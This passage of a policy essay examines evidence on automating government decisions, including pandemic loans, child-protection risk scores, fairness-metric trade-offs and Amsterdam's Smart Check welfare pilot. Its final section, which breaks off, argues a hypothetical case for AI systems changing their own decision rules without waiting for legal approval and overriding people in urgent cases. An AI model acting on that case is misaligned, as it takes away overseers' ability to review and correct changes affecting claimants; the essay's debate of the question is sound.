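During the COVID-19 pandemic, automation had the opposite effect on some disadvantaged applicants. The Paycheck Protection Program, which the United States Congress created in March 2020, provided about $800 billion in loans to small businesses through private lenders. The law set each loan at two and a half times the firm's monthly payroll, and the government guaranteed the full amount. Lenders received up to a thousand times their usual number of applications and largely decided for themselves whom to serve first.

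The most automated lenders were fintechs, financial companies that work mainly online. They made 17.4% of the loans but 53.6% of the loans to Black-owned firms (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024, *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*). This is weak evidence about automation, because fintechs differ from banks in other ways and may attract different applicants.

A better comparison came from 20 small and medium-sized banks that automated their processing during the programme. Customers still saw the same bank website, but software now checked the payroll documents and looked for fraud. Before the change, 4.4% of these banks' loans went to Black-owned firms. Automation raised that share by 6 percentage points relative to nearly 4,000 similar banks that did not automate. The two groups had followed similar trends before the change, though the researchers could observe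 only about three months of that period.

Howell and colleagues find support for three explanations. Automation lowers the cost of handling each loan, which matters because lenders earned a 5% fee on loans of up to $350,000. The average loan was $24,315 for Black-owned firms and $110,317 for White-owned firms, which brought in fees of about $1,200 and $5,500. A bank that processed applications by hand therefore had good reason to start with the large ones. Online lending also reaches neighbourhoods with few bank branches, where Black-owned firms are more common. After the researchers adjusted for loan size, location and other features of the firms, the effect of automation was still 4.3 points.

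The remaining explanation is that automation left less room for prejudice. A lender that cannot lose money on a loan has no financial reason to use an owner's race to predict whether the firm will repay. Yet when an online marketplace sent some 280,000 applications to lenders almost at random, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than similar firms to get a loan from a conventional lender. They were also 5.8 percentage points more likely to get no loan at all. There was no such gap among applications sent to fintechs. Automating a bank also made more difference in areas with more hostility towards Black people, as measured by data such as racist internet searches and tests of bias.

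The study has two limitations. The researchers mostly inferred owners' race from names and locations, although the results were similar among owners who had reported it themselves. The comparison of banks also measures each group's share of loans, which a bank can raise without lending to more of that group. The marketplace data help with the second problem because they include firms that received no loan.

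The absence of credit risk makes the evidence of prejudice stronger, but it also limits what other institutions can learn from the programme. The banks' software checked documents against a fixed formula, whereas in ordinary lending it would also have to predict who will repay. A predictive model could give a firm a low score without any banker's prejudice, because a firm whose owner started with less money may have less credit history and smaller reserves for a bad month. A system that calculates a rent supplement from payroll data does much the same as the banks' software, but a fraud score that suspends claims makes a kind of prediction that the loan programme never tested.

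### Adding a score to officials' judgement

Child protection agencies have tested predictions directly, though only as advice. In one of Colorado's largest counties, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to read new reports of abuse or neglect. They send an investigator in about 30% of cases. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial there that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. The teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for some households but not for others.

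The score estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. A statistical model calculated it mostly from the household's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. Social workers could ignore the score, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

The researchers measured results with hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's view of a family. Where teams had access to the score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A broader index of harm, which combined six kinds of hospital visit, also improved and narrowly met that threshold.

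Teams with the score investigated no more families than before, and no more of the children with high scores. They became better at recognising which children were in danger. They also noted changes in a family's circumstances more often, which suggests that the score let them spend less time searching through old files and more on the new report.

The results for disadvantaged groups are encouraging but much less certain. The estimates imply that the score at least halved differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but none of the reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result. The researchers traced this to an error in how the statistical software had combined the estimates, and have since corrected it.

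Among children with below-average risk scores, teams working without the tool investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children. With the tool, the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. It is believable that the tool narrowed the gap, though the size of the effect could be very different in another county.

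Allegheny County in Pennsylvania offers a larger sample, since more than half of its reports involve a Black child. Its screening tool, introduced in August 2016, goes further than Colorado's. It recommends an investigation by default for the highest scores, and a supervisor has to override it to close the report. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that before the county introduced the tool, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about White children. The tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points, mostly among high-risk reports. It also roughly halved the gap in removals from home within three months.

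For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues had a useful comparison group, because state law requires the county to investigate certain allegations regardless of the score. They conclude that wrong decisions became rarer for both Black and White children. But they judged decisions by whether the child later entered foster care, which the agency strongly influences, so this test is less independent than one based on hospital records. Co-author Rhema Vaithianathan also helped develop the similar tool in Colorado.

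The newest trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), had similar results. It covered 4,752 reports in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

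Officials still made the decisions in all three counties. The trials compare officials who have a score with officials who don't, so they support giving officials such a score, but they don't show what would happen if the score alone determined the decision.

### Outcomes nobody can observe

Judging software that would decide alone is harder, because a decision often determines which outcomes anyone can observe. In bail, the best-known case, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and only defendants who go home can miss their court date or commit a new offence. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and co-authors simulated what would happen if a statistical model made these choices. Researchers often cite the work as evidence that algorithms can improve on human decisions and may be less biased.

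Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 105 of them miss court. A model would also release 700, but it would jail 100 people whom the judge released, 40 of whom missed court, and release 100 whom the judge jailed. The number of missed appearances would then be 65 plus however many of the newly released people miss court. The total would fall to 75 if 10 of them did, and rise to 135 if 70 did. Court records don't show how many would have, because those 100 people were in jail. The model may predict 10, but the judge may have jailed them for something that is not in the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

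Kleinberg and co-authors got round part of the problem by using differences between judges. Some judges are stricter than others, and defendants come before them more or less by chance. The researchers could start with the people lenient judges had released, let the model choose which of them to jail until the overall jailing rate matched a strict judge's, and compare the results using known outcomes. This tests whether the model is better than strict judges at choosing whom else to jail, but it provides little evidence about people whom even the lenient judges would not release.

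Grimon and Mills faced the same difficulty when they estimated how Colorado's score would have performed on its own. They assumed the county would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. Where that rule and the social workers agreed, the researchers could use the child's actual hospital record. Where workers had investigated a child the rule would not have selected, the researchers assumed the child would have been no worse off without a visit, which favours the algorithm. For children only the rule would have selected, they tried a range of values for how much a visit helps.

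Even under these generous assumptions, a rule based on the score alone did no better than social workers who had the score, unless visits were extremely effective, and the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Estimating the effect on who gets investigated requires fewer assumptions. The rule would have sent investigators to Hispanic and low-income families considerably more often than social workers did without the tool.

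If a benefits office wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant gives up, the file looks the same as one for a correct refusal. A model trained on such files will learn from the wrongful refusals as if they were correct.

### Why the effects differ

Officials can be both prejudiced and helpful. One caseworker might doubt a cleaner's word because irregular workers seem unreliable, while another might ring the employer to ask about back pay. Automation can remove both the prejudice and the help, so whether a group gains depends on which affected it more.

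| | Indiana welfare | Pandemic loans | Colorado child protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What automation took over | Guidance from a caseworker | Checking documents and choosing whom to serve first | Part of the search through family history |
| Who supplied the information | Claimants, sometimes twice | Firms, under light checks | The agency, from its own records |
| Effect on disadvantaged people | Larger losses in poorer counties | More loans to Black-owned firms | Fewer injuries, and possibly smaller gaps |

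Howell and colleagues acknowledge that automation could have reduced lending to minority-owned firms if automated lenders had given applicants less personal help and those firms had needed it more. However, the loan programme required little more than evidence of payroll, most of which software could read. Indiana, by contrast, required proof of identity, every source of income and every deduction, and then removed the person who explained to applicants what was missing.

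Incentives probably mattered as well. A lender earned its fee only when it made a loan, so faster processing meant more approvals. But a refusal counts towards a processing-time target as much as an approval does. Workers at Indiana's call centres were so far behind that they sometimes recommended refusing a claim early to make their work look faster.

This explanation fits the evidence, but no one has tested it by varying one factor at a time. Indiana outsourced the work, closed off personal contact and ran the new system badly, all at the same time. A competent contractor with enough telephone staff might have lost far fewer recipients. The systems also served different people for different purposes, and all operated in the United States.

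None of these studies tested a language model or an AI agent. Indiana's website and call centres could not explain a mistake to a claimant. Because a current language model can do this at any hour and in many languages, it might restore some of the help that automation removed. It might also confidently give wrong advice to the people least able to notice. Evidence from call centres in 2008 or risk scores in 2020 cannot show which effect would be larger for which groups.

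### Recording a baseline before launch

An office can collect most of the evidence it needs while officials are still deciding cases. For the rent supplement, experienced staff would re-examine a random sample of past approvals, refusals and lapsed renewals, without being told the original results, and record the error rate for each group. Payroll or tax records could show how many people appeared to qualify but never claimed. The office should keep first claims and renewals apart, because in Indiana a single average hid opposite effects.

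The office could then introduce the software to its branches in random order. This would add little cost and give a better comparison than the one Indiana's rollout created by accident. The office could also vary the software and the personal help separately, so that some branches have both, some have one and some have neither. If irregular workers do well only where a caseworker still answers the telephone, the office should not pay for the software by dismissing caseworkers.

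Small trials can miss changes in disparity even when they detect an overall benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two error rates that average p, at the usual 5% significance level, an office needs roughly this many people on each side:

n ≈ 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

If wrong refusals fall from 15% to 10%, then p is 0.125, d is 0.05 and n is about 690, so the trial needs nearly 1,400 people in all. Detecting a five-point change in the gap between two groups takes about four times as many people, around 5,500, because it involves four uncertain rates instead of two. It takes even more if one group is small. An office that cannot include this many people should report that its trial could not have detected a moderate increase in disparity, rather than that there was no increase.

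Finally, the office should compare the software with other possible improvements as well as the baseline. Software may easily outperform an understaffed office with an eight-week backlog, but hiring ten more caseworkers or scheduling interviews earlier might also improve on it. When Indiana ended its contract with IBM in December 2009, it kept part of the modernisation but moved eligibility decisions back to local offices and gave people more opportunities to meet a caseworker.

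## Testing before launch which groups bear the errors

Once an office has a baseline, it can run the software on real claims without acting on the results. The office should use this test to measure how often the system's errors harm each group and to find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause. More training data won't help, for instance, if the model is predicting the wrong outcome.

### A target that stands in badly for need

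An office can only train a statistical model to predict something it has on record, which is often not what it cares about. In the best-known example, American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for additional help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a substitute for illness, and because Black patients had less access to care, their care cost less than that of equally ill White patients.

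Suppose two people are equally ill, but one costs 12,000 a year to treat and the other, who lives far from a clinic and misses appointments, costs 7,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly still ranks the first patient higher, so ordinary accuracy tests miss the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that it would have passed a conventional validity test.

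Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Chicago Booth reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions. By one measure, the change reduced the bias by 86%.

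A benefits office can make the same mistake if it looks for wrongful claims by predicting which overpayments it will recover. If a claimant doesn't contest a mistaken recovery, it looks correct in the files, as an uncontested wrongful refusal does. The model will therefore score irregular workers too high if they seldom object. To check, the office can ask experienced staff to re-examine the claims of people from each group who have the same score. If the staff find fewer wrongful claims among the irregular workers, the score overstates that group's risk.

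### Records shaped by past enforcement

A sensible target doesn't help much if the office has checked some groups for it more closely than others. O'Sullivan (2026) argues in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that fraud models usually learn from enforcement records in which poor and minority communities are over-represented, and so treat past surveillance as a sign of risk.

In an invented example, group A has 8,000 claims and group B has 2,000, and 4% of the claims in each group are wrongful. Investigators have checked a random 20% of A's claims and a random 40% of B's, and found 64 and 32 wrongful claims. If the office records every unchecked claim as honest, the recorded rate is 0.8% in A and 1.6% in B, and a model trained on these records will predict twice the risk for B. Counting only the checked claims gives the correct 4% for both groups, but only because investigators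 chose them at random. Investigators normally choose claims they suspect, and then neither calculation gives the true rate.

Leaving sensitive information out of the model may not solve this, because other inputs can indirectly reveal it. O'Sullivan's examples include frequent changes of address and short telephone calls, which may reflect poverty, migration or caring for relatives. Rotterdam examined whether inputs such as language skills linked its welfare model to nationality or origin. It could not rule this out and stopped developing an improved version, according to *reexamining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register.

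Adjusting the records statistically can also make results look fairer than they are. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study in which researchers resampled hiring data until the groups' underlying rates were equal. The usual measures then suggested parity, but comparison with data from audit studies showed that a disparity of about 10% remained.

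The random sample that staff re-examined for the baseline is a safer guide, because those claims weren't chosen on suspicion. If the sample is too small to estimate each group's rate, the office should draw more claims at random and keep the checks light, since most of the people checked will be honest.

### Two groups and their errors

Suppose such a sample confirms that 4% of claims are wrongful in both groups A and B. The system catches half of the wrongful claims in each group, but it falsely flags 5% of honest people in A and 10% in B.

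Group A has 320 wrongful claims, of which the system catches 160. It also flags 5% of the 7,680 honest claimants, or 384 people, so 29% of its 544 flags are correct. Group B has 80 wrongful claims, of which the system catches 40. It also flags 10% of the 1,920 honest claimants, or 192 people, so only 17% of its 232 flags are correct. An honest person in Group B is twice as likely to be flagged as one in Group A, and flags in Group B are more often wrong. The system is less accurate for Group B, and better data about the group might improve it.

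Now suppose 8% of claims in group B are wrongful, and engineers have made the error rates equal, so that in each group the system catches half of wrongful claims and flags 5% of honest people.

| | Group A (4% wrongful) | Group B (4% wrongful) | Group B (8% wrongful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful claims | 320 | 80 | 160 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 40 | 80 |
| False flags | 384 | 192 | 92 |
| Honest people flagged | 5% | 10% | 5% |
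| Flags that are correct | 29% | 17% | 47% |
| False flags as a share of the whole group | 4.8% | 9.6% | 4.6% |

An honest person now has the same chance of being flagged in either group, but a flag is correct 47% of the time in B and only 29% of the time in A. The office could make flags equally reliable, but then the groups would differ in how often honest people are flagged or how often wrongful claims are caught. To lower the figure in B to 29% while still catching 80 wrongful claims there, the system would have to flag 192 honest people, or 10.4% of them, compared with 5% in A. If it instead kept false flags at 5% of honest people, it could catch only 38 of the 160 wrongful claims in B, or 24%, compared with 50% in A.

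A formula shows why. Let p be the proportion of claims that are wrongful, c the proportion of those that the system catches, f the proportion of honest people it flags, and v the proportion of flags that are correct. Then:

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

If p differs between two groups while c and v are the same, f has to differ. All three can be the same for both groups only if the underlying rates are equal or prediction is perfect (v is 1 and f is 0). Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016). Jon Kleinberg and co-authors proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica journalists had reported that it falsely labelled Black defendants as high-risk more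 often than white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that its predictions were equally reliable for both groups, which could also be true.

### Choosing a cut-off and a measure

Unequal error rates can also arise when a system applies one cut-off to groups with different spreads of risk. Suppose an office flags everyone who scores above 0.70, and the only people who do are 20 of every 1,000 salaried claimants and 60 of every 1,000 irregular workers, all scoring 0.75. If the score is accurate for both groups, a quarter of the people flagged in each are honest, or 5 salaried claimants and 15 irregular workers. Honest irregular workers are then about three times as likely to be flagged, although the office treats everyone with the same risk alike. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) concludes that differences in error rates alone can't establish discrimination, since they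 may only reflect how risk is distributed.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a simulation of 20,000 people in two equal groups, with underlying rates of 50% and 30%. No single cut-off closed the gap in error rates between the groups. Separate cut-offs could close it, but people with the same risk would then be treated differently because of their group, which the law may forbid.

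These conflicts may be milder in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real-world datasets in which the trade-offs were often smaller than theory predicted. An office might therefore get several measures close to equal, even if it can't equalise them all. But it can't certify that a system is fair by adding more measures, because *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that no finite checklist of criteria is enough.

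The office therefore has to decide which error matters most, and that depends on what happens to the people flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal rates of missed cases across groups for a test that only triggers a second look, and equal false-flag rates for a decision to detain someone. Suspending the cleaner's rent supplement is closer to detention, so the office should first compare the share of honest people flagged in each group. If the system instead searches for people who are entitled to help and haven't claimed it, missed cases matter more.

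An office can also use the mathematics to excuse unequal results that come from faulty records. Suppose the recorded rate of 8% in group B is wrong because investigators treated innocent mistakes by 80 honest people as wrongful claims, and the true rate is 4%. If the system flags half of those 80 people, only 40 of its 172 flags in B are correct, or 23% instead of 47%. The true false-flag rate is 132 out of 1,920, or 6.9% instead of 5%. The test would have shown equal error rates and unusually reliable flags for a group that the system was treating worse. The office needs to know where its underlying rates came from before anyone accepts unequal results as unavoidable.

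### One model used by many institutions

An agency that tests only its own system can miss what happens to people who deal with several agencies. Suppose three agencies each wrongly refuse 10% of the same 1,000 entitled people. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one person loses all three benefits. If they use the same model and the same faulty records, the same 100 people could lose all three. Either way there are 300 wrongful refusals, and each agency's tests show the same 10% error rate.

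*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) named this concentration of bad results "outcome homogenization" and found in benchmark tests that sharing training data reliably made it worse. The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained about 4 million applications to 156 employers that had all bought screening software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the software compared their play with that of the employer's existing staff. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. The company stored each person's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one poor set of results could count against someone at every employer they applied to in that period.

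Some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to all the jobs, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of their ability. They compared their data with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Repeated rejections in that experiment were as common as chance would produce, but the researchers had made the applications about equally appealing, so differences in ability could not have caused repeated rejections. Better evidence comes from a simulation in which pymetrics ran 939 of the real applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 models, so none of the applicants was unsuitable for every job, though they had no way of knowing which employers to try.

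Buying from different suppliers may not prevent the problem. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked language models from ten providers to choose between pairs of invented job applicants, both before and after post-training, the later stage of training that makes a model more useful as an assistant. The share of applicants whom at least nine models tended to reject rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about skills and experience, which employers would welcome. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants, and afterwards the share rejected this widely was 20.1% among older applicants and 14.5% among younger ones. The models were fairly small and saw only brief profiles, so the figures may not carry over to the systems that employers use.

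Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is overstated. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A shared algorithm changes who those ten are and may make bias easier to find, because there is only one ranking to examine. They concede that more people succeed under varied algorithms if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, but reply that this assumes additional jobs.

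Their argument applies well to scarce public housing, where refusing one applicant usually means housing another, but less well to a benefit that the law grants to everyone who qualifies. When the office wrongly refuses the cleaner's supplement, no other claimant receives it, and an independent second system might have approved the cleaner for help from another programme. Agencies that share software should therefore compare their refusals, preferably through a body with legal authority to link the records.

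Pooling results across institutions can also hide disparities. American regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics' software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. If a supplier sold one model to twenty benefit offices, its average results could similarly hide disparities at individual offices.

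### Hiding group membership from the model

An office that finds a disparity may want to remove group membership from the model's inputs. If software decides alone, two people who differ only in their group will then get the same result. But when a biased person makes the decision with the model's help, removing group membership can increase the disparity, as Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) show in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*.

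Suppose a caseworker believes that irregular workers' claims are wrongful 10 percentage points more often than similar claims from salaried people, when the true difference is 2 points. A score that ignores the type of work gives the caseworker an average for both groups, and the caseworker still adds 10 points for irregular workers. Separate scores would show the caseworker that the difference is only 2 points, which could correct the belief.

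Gillis and colleagues tested the idea with 1,241 people, who guessed how others had done on a maths test and earned more for accurate guesses. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of other test-takers, either for men and women together or only for those of the same gender. Women had done better overall, but participants shown the combined average predicted that men had done better. Among those shown the same-gender average, the predicted gap was indistinguishable from zero.

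The researchers describe these results as preliminary. The cause was more complicated than plain prejudice, as participants mostly misjudged how education related to scores among men and women. Among men and women of the same age and education, separate averages widened the gap between predictions in women's favour.

An office can't assume its caseworkers would behave like people guessing maths scores. It also needs trustworthy records. If past enforcement has inflated the recorded rate for irregular workers, separate scores will confirm the caseworker's prejudice. So where people will make the final decision, the office should test both versions of the score and measure the caseworkers' decisions as well as the model's predictions.

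Testers need to know which groups people belong to, even if the model doesn't use that information. Only about 40% of the pymetrics applicants had reported their race, and Bommasani and colleagues believe that the missing data made them underestimate the disparities. An office can keep group data in a separate file that testers can open but caseworkers can't.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government ran many of these checks on Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications that it began designing in 2019. Normally a caseworker sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted the model to take over the first screening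 so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find more real problems.

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them, and chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect. The city consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, among others. It also assessed the effects on human rights and trained staff not to trust the model too much. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes three further employees who would handle a flagged application: one to check the flag, one to investigate and one to decide.

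The training data, which came from about 3,400 past investigations, were weaker. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that more than half of the people in the data were labelled as worth investigating. In practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

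The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports obtained enough data to compare several measures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
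| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures, but its flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data counted as worth investigating, so the measures were bound to conflict. The city chose to equalise false flags as a share of everyone in each group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But this measure can improve for a group merely because the records label more of its members as wrongdoers, which leaves fewer people who can count as wrongly flagged.

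To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had been worth investigating and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. The gap in false flags between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap in the reliability of flags grew. Parents, whom the model was already more likely to flag wrongly, fared even worse. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

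The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications over a few months in 2023. It flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that warranted it. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had shown a similar pattern before the pilot. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers also screened the same live applications, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

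Lighthouse Reports attributes the additional flags to a cut-off that was too low, but found the reversal harder to explain. A change in the mix of applicants may have caused it. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that some kinds of parity generally fail when underlying rates shift. Chance may also have contributed. If the model wrongly flagged about 20% of men, reliably detecting a 22% higher rate among women would take roughly 1,400 people of each sex, far more than the pilot included.

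In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Some team members had wanted about another year to improve the model.

### Whether the testing worked or the aim was wrong

The testing worked in the sense that the city found a serious bias before the model could hurt anyone, and ended the project when live results were poor. The city also learned that its caseworkers were biased, which few governments check for. Even without any disparity, the pilot would have given the city good reason to stop, because the model led to more people being investigated but did not find problems more reliably.

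But the people subject to the system had objected much earlier. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age. In March 2022 it called for an end to the whole experiment, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, if a system caught half of the fraud and flagged only 5% of honest applicants, about three in four of its flags would still be wrong. The city's share of wrong flags could have been lower, because it was also looking for unintentional mistakes, which are more common than fraud.

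O'Sullivan argues that a system can have equal error rates and still be predatory if its purpose is punitive. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Such a system would also make mistakes, but most would result in a resident getting an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that by stopping, the city had gone back to a process with biases of its own. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. These objections to stopping are a good reason to fix the caseworkers' screening, but a weak one for continuing with a model that had not improved on it.

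The pilot could show that this version of Smart Check was no better than caseworkers and that its errors fell unevenly across groups, but even a perfect result would not have settled whether the city should score every applicant for suspicion. That was a political decision, and it should have come before development. City council members learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of development and in the month the pilot was due to begin.

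### What a test report must contain

A test report should give readers enough information to disagree with the office's conclusion. For a system that flags or refuses claims, it needs at least the following:

- What the model predicts, and how that differs from what the law requires the office to decide. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* places this question at the first stage of development, before anyone has built a model.
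- Where the records came from, how heavily the office investigated each group in the past, and what a random sample of claims showed.
- The number of correct flags, false flags, missed cases and correctly cleared claims in each group, and in combinations of groups where the numbers allow. Readers can calculate all the measures in this section from those four counts, and can see when a group is too small to support a conclusion.
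- Which measure the office chose to equalise, who chose it, and what happened to the others.
- Separate results for each benefit and office, next to the officials' baseline and with any loss of caseworker help included.
- Results for every version, including the ones that failed, and the results that the office had agreed in advance would stop the launch.
- Any other institutions that use the same model or data, and how many people more than one of them refused.

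The minister or council that authorises the system should see the full report before deciding whether to approve it. Claimants' representatives should get the report at the same time, with help in reading it, because they may notice that an input, such as frequent changes of address, is common among their members. Independent auditors need more than the report, since an office can choose tests that make its system look good. In Amsterdam, Lighthouse Reports designed its own tests, and the city ran them on the confidential data and returned only totals. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. An auditor with a legal right to inspect the data would not have to rely on the city's figures.

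Bone and colleagues recommend that a central regulator run standard audits of models that many institutions share. The regulator could then compare results across organisations. Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to consider requiring companies to give researchers access, partly because unflattering findings like theirs may discourage others from sharing data voluntarily.

The office should publish the group counts and its reasons for launching. This would not tell a fraudster how to stay below the cut-off. The office also has to correct what it publishes when later results contradict it, including results from checks after launch. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as "out of use". But it still describes the model as better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate, and does not mention what happened in the pilot.

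## How far an AI system should be allowed to manage itself

A test before launch applies only to the version that the office tested. Amsterdam's staff reweighted Smart Check's training data and set its cut-off themselves, so someone always knew which version was running. A system that manages itself, as the UAE government wants its agents to do, can make such changes between one claim and the next.

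### From self-repairing computers to self-enforced rules

The idea of self-managing systems comes from computer administration. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM argued that large computer systems were becoming too complicated for people to install, tune and repair by hand. They took their model from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious attention. Administrators would set general goals, and the machines would work out the details. Such a system would be self-configuring, self-healing, self-optimising and self-protecting.

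In a benefits office, a self-configuring system would connect itself to a new payroll database, and a self-healing one would switch to a backup if that database failed. A self-optimising system would move computing power to whichever queue was growing. Few people would want an official to approve each of these steps, and success is easy to define because the database either responds or doesn't. Self-protection is riskier because a system that blocks a flood of forged applications may also block honest applicants.

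In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM, the engineer Rahul Chandel extends self-management from running machines to obeying rules. Chandel's team ran a messaging platform that delivered two million notifications a second across 47 markets, while every new algorithm waited weeks for legal review. Chandel proposes software that interprets changing policies, enforces them on itself and corrects violations before the harm spreads.

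One reader objected that this puts the system in charge of governing itself, and that restarting a crashed program is nothing like refusing someone medical coverage. Chandel replied that people would still write the rules and that the proposal covers only routine operations, such as fraud detection and transaction monitoring. But the cleaner's rent supplement was suspended because of a fraud score, so that limit gives claimants little protection.

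In *AI Autonomous Governance*, Wei separates two powers that Chandel's proposal combines. Autonomy in execution is the power to decide how to carry out a task, while governance autonomy covers whether to do the task, whether the result is right and what to do when it is wrong. An office can grant an AI system autonomy in execution without granting it governance autonomy.

### The case for self-management

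Suppose an office decides 10,000 claims a day, and its software wrongly refuses 20 of them because of the missing provision on back pay. Staff notice the fault after two days, but lawyers take six weeks to approve any change of procedure, and by then the software has wrongly refused 880 people. A system that detected officials overturning these refusals and corrected the formula by the end of the second day would have wrongly refused only 40, so the other 840 people have lost their supplement because of the legal safeguard.

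Slow human approval does the most harm to people with the least savings. A household with three months' savings can live through a six-week review, but a household with none falls behind on the rent in the first month.

A system could also correct its mistakes more evenly. Offices often correct the files of people who appeal, and irregular workers may appeal less often than salaried people. Software that finds a mistake can reopen every file with the same mistake, including those of people who never appealed.

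An AI system sometimes has to act before it can consult anyone. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of driver-assistance systems, which override drivers who react too slowly to avoid a crash. An office might face a similar problem if a corrupted payroll file arrived on a Friday night and made thousands of tenants' earnings appear to have doubled. If the software had to wait for Monday's meeting before responding, it would refuse claims all weekend.

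### What speed can justify

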